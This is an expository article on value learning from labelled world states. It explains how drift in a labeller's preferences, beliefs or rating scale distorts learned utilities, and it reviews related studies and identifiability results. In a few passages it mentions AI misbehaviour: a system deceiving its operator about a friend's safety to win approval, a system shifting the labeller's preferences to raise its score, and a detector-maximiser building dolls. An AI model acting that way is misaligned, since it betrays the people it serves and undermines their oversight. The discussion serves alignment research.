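# Learning utility functions from labelled world states when the labeller's preferences change

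## World states, labels and the person who gives them

Learning a utility function from labelled world states is a proposed way of giving an AI system goals without writing them down. The designers show the system many descriptions of how the world might be, each with a number for how good some person judges it to be. A learning algorithm looks for a rule that reproduces the numbers, and the system then tries to bring about states that the rule scores highly. The method belongs to value learning, the wider effort to derive a system's goals from evidence about what people want. In most machine learning, the right label stays the same however long the labelling takes, as with a picture of a cat. But a person who rates thousands of possible worlds over several months may come to want different things, believe different things, or mark more harshly.

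### One resident and her town

Suppose a town council wants a planning system that aims at what one resident, Ana, would consider a good town. From March to November, Ana reads 2,000 short descriptions of the town as it might be in ten years and marks each from 0 to 100. She gives 70 to a description in which a tram runs along the high street until midnight. A model then learns to predict her marks, and the council hopes the predictions will also hold for versions of the town she never read about.

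Each description is a world state, an account of how things are or would be that a person can judge as better or worse. Ana's mark is a label. A label can also be a choice between two states, and a person's choices do not always match their marks. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points to experiments in which people judged the same object differently when they compared it with an alternative and when they rated it alone. The labelled descriptions make up the training set, which is fixed if Ana stops labelling before the system does anything. Supervised learning means adjusting a model until its outputs match the labels in the training set. The council wants a utility function, a rule that gives every world state a number, higher for better. Deployment begins when the council starts to use the system and build the trams and car parks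 it recommends.

A label on a world state is supposed to apply to the facts, whereas a system rewarded whenever Ana looks pleased could earn the reward by deceiving her. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. If it reports that the friend is safe in both cases, a trusting operator will prefer the second option, though hardly anyone who knew the facts would.

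### What goes into a label

A simple formula describes the labelling process:

y = g(x, c) + noise

Here y is the label and x is the world state. The labeller's condition, c, is everything about the labeller at that moment that affects the label, including preferences, beliefs and use of the rating scale. The function g maps x and c to a rating, and the noise covers chance variation, such as a slip of the mouse or an arbitrary choice between 68 and 70. Nearly every difficulty in the subject arises because the labels depend on both x and c, while a utility function takes only x.

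Others have arrived at much the same formula. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, write θ for a person's "cognitive state", which takes in anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, emotions included. They argue that current methods for learning from human feedback do not pull these ingredients apart, so that what the methods learn reflects the whole cognitive state and not the preferences alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a version for comparisons. In the notation above, the probability that Ana picks state x over state x′ is

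P(x over x′) = σ(g(x, c) − g(x′, c))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability, with a difference of zero giving one half. Comparisons have one small advantage: if Ana starts marking every town 20 points lower, the differences stay as they were.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out when c can be treated as noise and averaged out by collecting more labels. If the effects of raters' conditions are independent across raters and over time, and centre on a stable preference, averaging gradually removes them. If a condition persists and pushes judgments in one direction, its influence remains however many labels are collected. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about stressed annotators and a way to test it. It does not measure the size of the effect, but the statistical point does not depend on that measurement. The problem is most serious with a single labeller,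 because there is nobody else to average over and a change in the labeller's preferences in June affects every label from then on.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets contain the items, the choices and often the time of each choice, but hardly ever a direct measure of the rater's state. Practitioners know about the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", labels that change over time, among the common sources of error in preference data, and prescribes calibration tasks and periodic audits.

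### Three reasons for a lower mark

In November, Ana sees the same description of the tram town again and gives it 50. Any of the following three histories would produce that number.

Ana has had a baby. She understands the description as she did in March and uses the scale the same way, but she now cares more about quiet evenings than about getting home late. This is preference change because she values the same state differently.

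Alternatively, this could be belief change, in which her values stay the same but she learns something new. She has always valued the town at 72 with both the tram and the swimming baths, and at 32 with the tram but no baths. The description does not mention the baths, so she has to estimate the chance that they will close. In March she put it at 5 per cent, which gives 0.95 × 72 + 0.05 × 32 = 70. By November she had learned from the council's accounts that it may sell the baths to pay for the tram, so she put the chance at 55 per cent, which gives 0.45 × 72 + 0.55 × 32 = 50.

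Another possibility is scale change. The labeller has read several hundred descriptions of delightful towns and now keeps marks above 60 for the exceptional ones, but the tram town has the same place in her ranking as before.

A designer who sees only a 70 and a 50 cannot tell these histories apart, and they call for different responses. If Ana's beliefs changed, the description needs to mention the baths, which it left out. If her scale changed, the marks only need converting. If her preferences changed, somebody has to decide whether the system should serve her March preferences or her November ones, which is a separate dispute. Ana's other labels may help the designer tell which change occurred. A new taste for quiet should lower her marks for noisy towns and leave the rest unchanged, a harsher scale should lower nearly all her marks, and a worry about the baths should not affect her mark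 for any description that says they stay open.

There is a good deal of evidence for scale change, mostly from health research, where investigators ask patients to rate their own health before and after treatment. In a scripted example in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient rates his pain as 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards, then looks back and decides that the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one. The term for such effects, "response shift", came out of education research in 1979. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes the puzzling result that led to it. After a course meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, yet said in interviews that the course had done them good. The investigators suspected that participants had acquired a stricter idea of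 what dogmatism was.

Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies of this kind in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. They separate recalibration, which is scale change, from reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of life counts, which comes close to preference change. A third category, reconceptualisation, covers people who redefine the thing they are rating, and doesn't fit neatly under either scale change or preference change. Some response shift appeared in 130 of the 150 studies, but in only 793 of the 4,868 individual tests, about 16 per cent. Median recalibration effects mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, while those for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation rarely passed 0.15. These figures concern patients and their own health, so they are little guide to how far a resident would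 drift while rating imaginary towns. But they do make it risky to treat a change in labels as a change in preferences, since changes in how patients used the scale were, if anything, larger than the other two kinds of shift. The different kinds also tend to occur together. In *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, patients who redefined what they were rating had commonly changed their priorities as well.

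Preference change is harder to separate from belief change than the swimming baths example suggests, because people want many things for the sake of something else. Someone who wants a tram for the clean air will want it less after learning that electric buses do as well. This is belief change, since they want clean air as much as before. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that even addiction and fashion can be explained without any change in basic tastes. On their account, a person who stops wearing last decade's jacket still wants distinction, but the jacket no longer provides it. Their argument shows that many shifts can be explained this way, but not that the explanation is true in each case, since losing a friend, for example, can end a person's taste for parties without teaching them anything about parties.

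It is also unclear whether hunger, fatigue and temper change a person's preferences. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly enough to include any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. On that definition, if Ana is tired one evening, her preferences change for as long as the tiredness lasts. Carroll and colleagues are more reluctant to count such cases as preference changes. They argue that someone who turns down breakfast right after eating breakfast has not obviously changed their preferences, and that a person who has only learned something new should generally not count as having a new reward function, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that scores each step. But they also expect that designers will often have to treat such things as part of preferences because there is no good way to model them separately.

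### Changes that the system causes

Some of Ana's preferences would have changed between March and November even if nobody had built a planning system. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) gather evidence that preferences change with age, with bodily states such as hunger, and with people's own choices. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Labelling can also change preferences. Based on studies of framing and question order, Kanwal and Tran treat eliciting a preference as an intervention in it, so labelling 2,000 descriptions may leave Ana with views on trams that she did not hold in February.

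Deployment adds another cause of preference change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or posts a user sees. They call a shift "natural" if it would have occurred without the recommender, and approximate natural shifts as those that would occur if the items were chosen at random. They attribute any difference from this baseline to the recommender. For Ana, the comparison is between her preferences after two years with the planning system's advice and the preferences she would have had without it. She can only be questioned in the first case, so any estimate of the difference needs a model of how she changes.

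A fixed training set contains only the changes in Ana's preferences that happened while she was labelling. Her preferences can change in other ways during deployment, and a system whose score depends on her future labels may even score higher by changing her preferences.

### Why anyone wanted explicit utilities

The idea of learning values in this way took shape in a literature about machines far more capable than people. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, on the ground that collecting reward is not a human goal and a very capable system would pursue it at people's expense. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, starts with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. As evidence comes in, the probabilities shift, and the agent rates an action by averaging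 over the pool:

value of an action = Σ P(U | evidence) × (expected U if the agent takes the action)

with the sum running over every utility function U in the pool. The designers do not need to know the right U. They do need to tell the agent what counts as evidence about it, and for Ana's labels that means an account of g and c: how far a mark of 50 in November should count against a tram depends on what else changed since March.

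Soares brought the proposal closer to ordinary machine learning. Nobody can write down a formal test for cats in a video, but a recogniser can learn one from labelled examples, and the same approach might work for outcomes. Writing the goal by hand had failed even in theory. One early suggestion was to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and have a powerful system maximise what it detected, but Soares points out that the easiest way to do so is to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic dolls. In the learned version, the system builds a causal model of its world, predicts the outcomes of its available actions and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest, correcting its ratings as it receives more labelled data. Soares presented this as a research direction with many open problems, including that the operator is a "fuzzy, ever-changing part of reality".

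Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning chatbots, is a more modest form of this approach. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most such pipelines still fit one reward model to all raters' labels, although even a single person's judgments can shift with experience and new goals.

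Copying people would be simpler than learning what they value, but the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that a system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that knows what they care about can look for ways of getting it that they would never have found. A perfect imitation of the council's planner would only produce the planner's own plans, while a system with Ana's utility function could search millions of layouts that no planner has considered. This would work only if such a function exists and is right about those layouts too. A reader of the essay questioned whether it exists, arguing that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so there may be no single complete utility function to learn. The essay's author replied that anyone who believed this had good reason to think the whole framework doomed, and suggested that one way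 out was to take the person as they are now, including their memories, as the fixed starting point.

Ana's case is milder because she has changed over eight months, not over an alternative life. It can also be stated more exactly, as three questions. Can any method use her labels to recover a utility function that does not vary with her condition? What would such a method have to assume about how she labels and how she changes? If it succeeds on the 2,000 descriptions, will the result still hold once the council starts building and Ana is living with the consequences?

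## What a model learns when it ignores changes in the labeller

The council's easiest option is to ignore the dates on Ana's 2,000 marks and train a pooled model, which treats all the labels as if they came from one person whose preferences never changed. A designer who never recorded the dates also ends up with a pooled model. We can work out exactly what such a model learns, whether it is trained on marks or on choices.

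### Marks turn into weighted averages

Models that predict numbers usually learn by minimising squared error. For each label, the training program squares the gap between the prediction and the label, and it adjusts the model to make the total as small as it can. Suppose a labeller has marked the same town n times, giving y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₙ, and the model must predict one number m for it. The total is

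(y₁ − m)² + (y₂ − m)² + … + (yₙ − m)²

and it is smallest when the gaps above m cancel the gaps below it, which happens when m is the mean of the labels. A flexible model with plenty of data does this for every state at once. In terms of the labelling process y = g(x, c) + noise, it learns

û(x) = Σ P(c | x) × g(x, c)

where the sum runs over the labeller's conditions, and P(c | x) is the share of state x's labels that the labeller gave in condition c. Chance variation averages away. The conditions stay in the formula as weights.

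Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for the case where every state is labelled under the same mix of conditions. They consider it a fairly benign failure, since average utility is at least well understood. In a project that lasts for months, though, different states can easily be labelled under different mixes of conditions.

Take another resident, Ben, who marks two towns out of 10, a quiet one and a busy one, many times over the year. Early on, Ben wants peace and gives the quiet town 8 and the busy town 4. By the summer he is bored, and he gives the quiet town 2 and the busy town 6. If 75 per cent of the quiet town's labels are early, its average is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. The other figures follow in the same way:

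| Quiet-town labels given early | Busy-town labels given early | Quiet town's average | Busy town's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 25% | 75% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |

Ben behaves the same way in all three rows, but the model ranks the quiet town higher in the top row, the busy town higher in the middle row, and the two equally in the bottom row. The ranking depends only on the collection schedule. Collecting ten times as many labels on the same schedule would only increase the model's confidence in that ranking.

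Shuffling the descriptions helps because it gives both towns about the same share of early labels. But the ranking still depends on how much of the labelling happened before Ben changed. If the early share is p, the quiet town averages 2 + 6p and the busy town 6 − 2p, so the quiet town leads whenever p is more than half. The tie in the bottom row doesn't match Ben's preferences at any point in the year, because he preferred the quiet town by four points before he changed and the busy town by four points afterwards.

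Most labellers will mark each description only once, as Ana mostly did. The model then averages across similar descriptions, because when it has few labels for one town, its estimate also depends on the labels for similar towns. If the council wrote its descriptions of quiet towns first, all of those towns would have marks from the spring.

Uneven schedules are common. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the site changes how often each model appears as it adds new models and retires old ones. An older model therefore gets its votes from earlier visitors.

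### Choices turn into a count of wins

When Ben compares the two towns, he sees them at the same moment, so his condition is the same for both. But different pairs can still come up in different seasons, and comparisons also distort the result in a way that marks do not.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but is not an input to the model. In one of their examples, annotators' preferences depend on the day of the week or the month, but the learned utility function ignores the date. A labeller's changing condition is also hidden context. In their analysis, the labeller picks whichever state has the higher utility in the current context, and the model learns only from how often each state is picked over each other state. It fits one fixed score per state to those frequencies using the usual S-shaped function.

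The scores that come out rank the states by their Borda count, a quantity named after a voting rule. The Borda count of a state is the average probability that the labeller picks it over the states in the set:

B(x) = (1/N) × Σ p(x, x′)

where N is the number of states, p(x, x′) is the probability that the labeller picks x over x′, and a state counts as beating itself half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one state gets a higher learned utility than another exactly when it has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model free to give each state any score. The reason is fairly simple. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores from growing without limit, training stops only when each state's predicted total of wins equals its observed total. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the states with more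 observed wins must end up with the higher scores.

A model trained on comparisons can rank states differently from their average utility, because each comparison counts the same however strong the preference. Suppose Ben works nights for two months out of every five. When he works days, he rates a town without night buses at 75 and one with them at 70, because the buses are a little noisy. When he works nights, he rates the town without night buses at 20 and the other still at 70. The average is 53 without night buses and 70 with them. But Ben prefers the town without them in 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the model ranks it higher.

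Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a version of this problem with many people. A college-admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would slightly rather hear about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's general formula for raters who pass through different states, the training signal is the average of the choice probabilities over those states, and a single set of scores has to fit that average. Averaging probabilities differs from averaging utilities because the S-shaped curve that converts utility differences into probabilities flattens large differences.

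The Borda count is also an average percentile. It is the fraction of states that x beats under each condition, averaged over the conditions. If a designer asks for choices, a harsher scale that keeps Ana's order leaves every percentile unchanged, but the strength of her preferences is lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that plays down extreme utilities gives too little weight to the Pell Grant students, but also limits how far a small group with extreme views can pull the result.

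In a Borda count, the ranking of two states can also depend on which other states are in the set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though a majority prefers blue to either alternative. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. The result would be the same if the five rankings came from one labeller on five different days. A council could therefore change the order of the attractive towns by adding a few unappealing ones to the set.

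A compromise can also be ranked too low. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case in which the option with the highest total utility never comes first on any single question, and the Borda count does not select it. For a labeller who changes, that option might be a moderately lively town that both the early and the late Ben would be happy enough to live in.

Comparisons can still produce the right ranking in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average utility if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every state and the noise is reasonably well behaved. A labeller whose attention wanders at random might come close to meeting these conditions. Ben does not, because his change lowers the utility of quiet towns and raises that of busy ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm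 can recover the order of average utilities in every case from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. In their model, users choose with some randomness, and a number β sets how closely their choices follow differences in utility. If each user supplies a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least roughly β/2 for some population. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a distortion of at least roughly β. If the designers also require the system to stay close to its original behaviour, its distortion can grow exponentially with β or without limit, depending on how they sample the pairs that users compare. The paper is about populations,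 but its formulas would be the same if the different utilities belonged to one person at different times. Gölz and colleagues note that the problem disappears for a single fixed set of utilities. If someone's preferences never changed and they answered the same question often enough, the frequency of each answer would reveal how strongly they felt.

### Detecting hidden context

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues offer, distributional preference learning, gives each state a whole distribution of possible utilities in place of a single score. In the simpler of two versions the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and spread σ(x), and the predicted probability that x beats x′ is

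Φ( (μ(x) − μ(x′)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(x′)²) )

where Φ is another S-shaped function. A large spread pulls the prediction towards one half, so training gives wide curves to states that win and lose in ways a single score cannot explain. The other version, which they call categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values. In both, the spread represents disagreement between hidden contexts, so it need not shrink as data accumulates.

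The first test of the method used an artificial problem. Each option has a value a between 0 and 1. If a is below 0.8, the option's utility is a. If a is above 0.8, a hidden coin toss makes the utility either 2a or zero, so the average is still a. An ordinary model trained on comparisons followed the Borda count instead of the average utilities. The Borda count scores the options above 0.8, which are the best on average, about the same as options worth 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 wide distributions.

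The test on real data used a collection of human judgments published by the AI company Anthropic. Each item is a conversation with two possible final replies from a chatbot. For half the items, raters picked the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. Mixing the halves without saying which is which creates a hidden context that the experimenters know about. They measured its effect with

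r² = variance of μ(x) / (variance of μ(x) + average of σ(x)²)

which is the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain. They also took prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, known as jailbreaks, and checked how often an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

| Training labels | r², bell-curve version | r², categorical version | Ordinary model prefers the harmful reply | Ordinary model's accuracy on helpfulness |
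|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

r² is clearly lowest on the mixed labels for both versions, so the method detected the mixture. Its output was also somewhat useful. When the experimenters scored each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, which penalises replies that get different ratings under the two standards, the categorical model preferred the harmful reply in 13.4 per cent of cases, and its helpfulness accuracy was 66.2 per cent.

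In Ana's case, this method would probably give wide distributions for towns with trams, so the council would know where to look. But a single r² is hard to interpret without a comparison. The categorical version gave an r² of 0.53 for the unmixed harmlessness labels, and the bell-curve version gave the same figure for the mixture. A wide distribution also doesn't show whether Ana changed permanently in June or changes with the weather, or whether she has a new preference or a new belief. The method also treats the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws, whereas a change like Ben's moves the utilities of quiet and busy towns in opposite directions at the same time. Telling such cases apart requires a model that explicitly represents the labeller's condition, or at least some repeated questions.

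### How often people change their answers

All this would matter little if people rarely changed their answers. The most careful measurement of how often they do is in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and how much the patient drank before diagnosis. Participants were meant to complete five sessions of 60 comparisons each, with up to three days between sessions. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

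Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognise them. Two were easy, with seven of the eight features favouring the same patient. The other four involved harder trade-offs, and in the hardest two the features split four against four. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often on the hard comparisons. People who weighed more features were less consistent, and those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude from these patterns that the changes are not purely random noise.

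Someone with settled priorities may still waver over a close call, so a changed answer does not show whether their priorities have changed. The study therefore measured lasting change separately. It fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session, then counted how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. The models disagree if a participant's priorities change, but should stay roughly the same if the participant only answers repeated questions inconsistently.

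The two measures correlate at 0.65 and are not fully independent, since 60 erratic answers also produce an erratic model. Agreement between session models fell as the sessions got further apart, which is better evidence of real change because noise alone would not cause it. However, the correlation between agreement and time apart was only −0.12, so the average participant's preferences drifted only slightly over two weeks.

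Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people who were stable on both, 153 who were unstable on both, 49 who gave steady answers while their models changed, and 55 who gave unsteady answers while their models stayed steady. Because the cuts are at the median, these counts do not measure how common instability is. People with steady answers came to rely on fewer features over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting tired. Those who were unstable on both measures used many features throughout and kept changing the weight they put on each. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show why a person changed, even when they are recorded over several sessions.

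The instability made people harder to predict. In one type of model, trained separately for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for those unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. A pooled model, a version of the older language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, did worse than the individual models in all four groups. When a model was trained on one session at a time and tested on later ones, errors for the participants unstable on both measures increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions tested, and the result for the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. The study covered days, compared with the eight months of Ana's labelling, and its participants were laypeople deciding about imaginary patients.

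### Beliefs about the system

A labeller's answers can also change while their values stay the same. For example, a labeller might compare two routes for a self-driving car, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long one inland. The cliff route is better if the car steers perfectly but disastrous if it doesn't, so the labeller's choice depends on how well they think the car steers.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect labels. They told participants that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying the law and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. Each pair showed a faster drive and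 a more cautious one on the same route, both legal.

People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the groups do not overlap. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. Dandekar and colleagues began with 259 participants but analysed only 46 in each group, after quality checks and some random removals to make the groups equal. They also used only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can alter labels, but it gives a poor estimate of how much they do so in ordinary labelling.

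A separate simulation measured how a labeller's mistaken belief about an agent affects what the agent earns. A simulated labeller compared paths across a grid that had a cliff, and an agent learned from the answers. The agent earned an average of 7.92 when it moved without error and the labeller correctly assumed this, but 3.47 when the labeller wrongly assumed that it acted at random half the time. The labeller wanted the same outcome in both cases.

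Labellers' beliefs about AI systems are likely to change over a long project. In *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through repeated sessions with a chatbot, participants in every condition came to see it as more competent and more useful. If labellers in a driving project gained confidence similarly, they would come to rate faster driving more favourably, and a model trained on all their labels together would blend their earlier, more cautious preferences with their later ones.

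### Drift among people who rate language models

Until recently, little was known about drift in the labels used to train and rank chatbots, because the datasets seldom include two answers from the same person to the same question. Three papers from 2026 provide some of the missing evidence.

The smallest is a check within *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use what they remember about them. Ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68 per cent). The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, and a single repeat cannot distinguish a lasting change in preference from inconsistent judgement.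 Still, the rates of change were higher than in the kidney study, and the questions came from the participants' own use of ChatGPT.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for cases in which one annotator had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they differed by that much in 240 of 673. One annotator scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Among 44 of the PRISM cases in which the material was identical, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to annotators having no real opinion and 14 to opinions made up on the spot. Their scheme has no separate category for annotators who permanently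 changed their minds, so their results don't show how common that was.

If they are right about the 25, those labels contain no utility to average, which is a more basic problem than averaging itself. The inconsistency doesn't cancel out either. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Part of the gap in ratings may be an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however good or bad their judgment is.

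Chen, Zheng and Zhu's study of Chatbot Arena is far larger and follows people for longer. Visitors can vote for one of two answers, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen and colleagues took 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time, because the developer had published a fixed version or the model's weights were public. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 per cent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

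They checked whether something other than the voters could explain the rise, but it persisted after they controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and between changes to the website. It also appeared within individual voters, as far as network addresses can identify them. Among those active for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain it. People who first arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. Encountering a strong model did not make voters harsher in their very next vote, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

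Choices between the two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change on average, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share did fall for a few months in the sparser data from 2023. The general pattern is what we would expect if people's standards rose and their order of preference stayed the same.

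Ben's two towns have a close parallel here. Suppose two pairs of models are equally good, but visitors judged one pair mainly in the autumn of 2023 and the other six months later. At 1.71 points a month, the share of "both are bad" votes would be about 10 points higher for the later pair, only because visitors judged it later. A pooled model trained on those votes would learn that the later pair is worse.

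Nearly all the models shared the rise, which let Chen and colleagues remove most of it. For each of eighteen frequently judged models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The unchanged models served as what might be called anchor states, fixed items that people judge repeatedly so that changes in the judges can be detected. The subtraction removes a change in the voters whatever its cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that votes cannot show whether people raised their standards or only looked more closely for faults. If people's needs had really grown, a measure of current satisfaction should include the change.

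## Assumptions that allow utilities to be separated from changes in the labeller

A pooled model goes wrong because its inputs don't include when Ana gave each mark. The obvious fix is to add the date to each description or, better still, notes on how tired Ana was and what she had recently read about the council. The model can then learn g(x, c), the mark Ana would give town x in condition c. With plenty of marks for every kind of town in every condition, this is ordinary supervised learning and requires no theory of what Ana really wants. The model would correctly predict 70 for the tram town in March and 50 in November.

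The council has to build one town, so its planning system needs a single u(x) to maximise, but g can rank the towns differently in different conditions. The council could pick one condition, such as Ana's in her last month of labelling, but that is a decision about which of her preferences count. If it wants whatever stayed the same throughout, the designers have to divide g into a part due to the town and a part due to Ana's condition, and the marks do not show where to divide it.

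### Many utility functions fit the same labels

Take a favourable case, in which Ana has one lasting utility for each town and her condition affects only how she turns it into a mark:

y = g_c(u(x))

Now choose any invertible function h, meaning one that never turns two different numbers into the same number. Replace u with h(u), and let the labelling rule undo h before it does anything else:

u′(x) = h(u(x)) and g′_c(v) = g_c(h⁻¹(v))

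Then g′_c(u′(x)) = g_c(h⁻¹(h(u(x)))) = g_c(u(x)), so the new pair gives the same mark as the old one for every town in every condition. If h is increasing, u′ ranks the towns in the same order as u but may not preserve the strength of Ana's preferences. If h(u) = −u, the ranking reverses, and under the new labelling rule Ana gives her highest marks to the towns she likes least.

Without the favourable assumption, any utility function fits the marks. If y = u(x) + s(x, c), then for any u we can choose an s that makes up the difference. Ana marked the tram town 70 in March and 50 in November. Its utility could be 70, with November gloom taking off 20, or 50, with spring cheerfulness adding 20, or 10, with Ana exaggerating by 60 in March and 40 in November. More marks wouldn't narrow the choice, because we could choose an s that fits those too.

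Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this for behaviour of any kind. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer knows the whole policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in every situation, but sees neither p nor R. They show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward function is. Watching the person for longer cannot help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. A system that acts on the wrong R can do great harm. Whatever it does, there is some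 reward function under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

A natural reply is that "Ana marks towns honestly" is a simpler story than "Ana exaggerates by 60 in March and by 40 in November", and that we should prefer simple stories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both p and R. By that measure, three absurd explanations come out among the simplest:

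- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces this behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

Each of these pairs of planner and reward function takes little more code than the policy alone. No pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible pair also gives another pair of nearly the same length that produces the same policy. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

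Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would endorse is distinctly more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine less. They offer this as a conjecture, but even if it is false, the explanation people would endorse is at best about as simple as the absurd ones.

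### How far the theorem applies to labels

Marking a town is behaviour, so the theorem applies in full to an observer who sees Ana type numbers but doesn't know why. The council knows more because it asked her to give better towns higher marks. If the council assumes she did, h must be increasing, which rules out the possibilities that Ana has no preferences or that her preferences are the reverse of those she reports.

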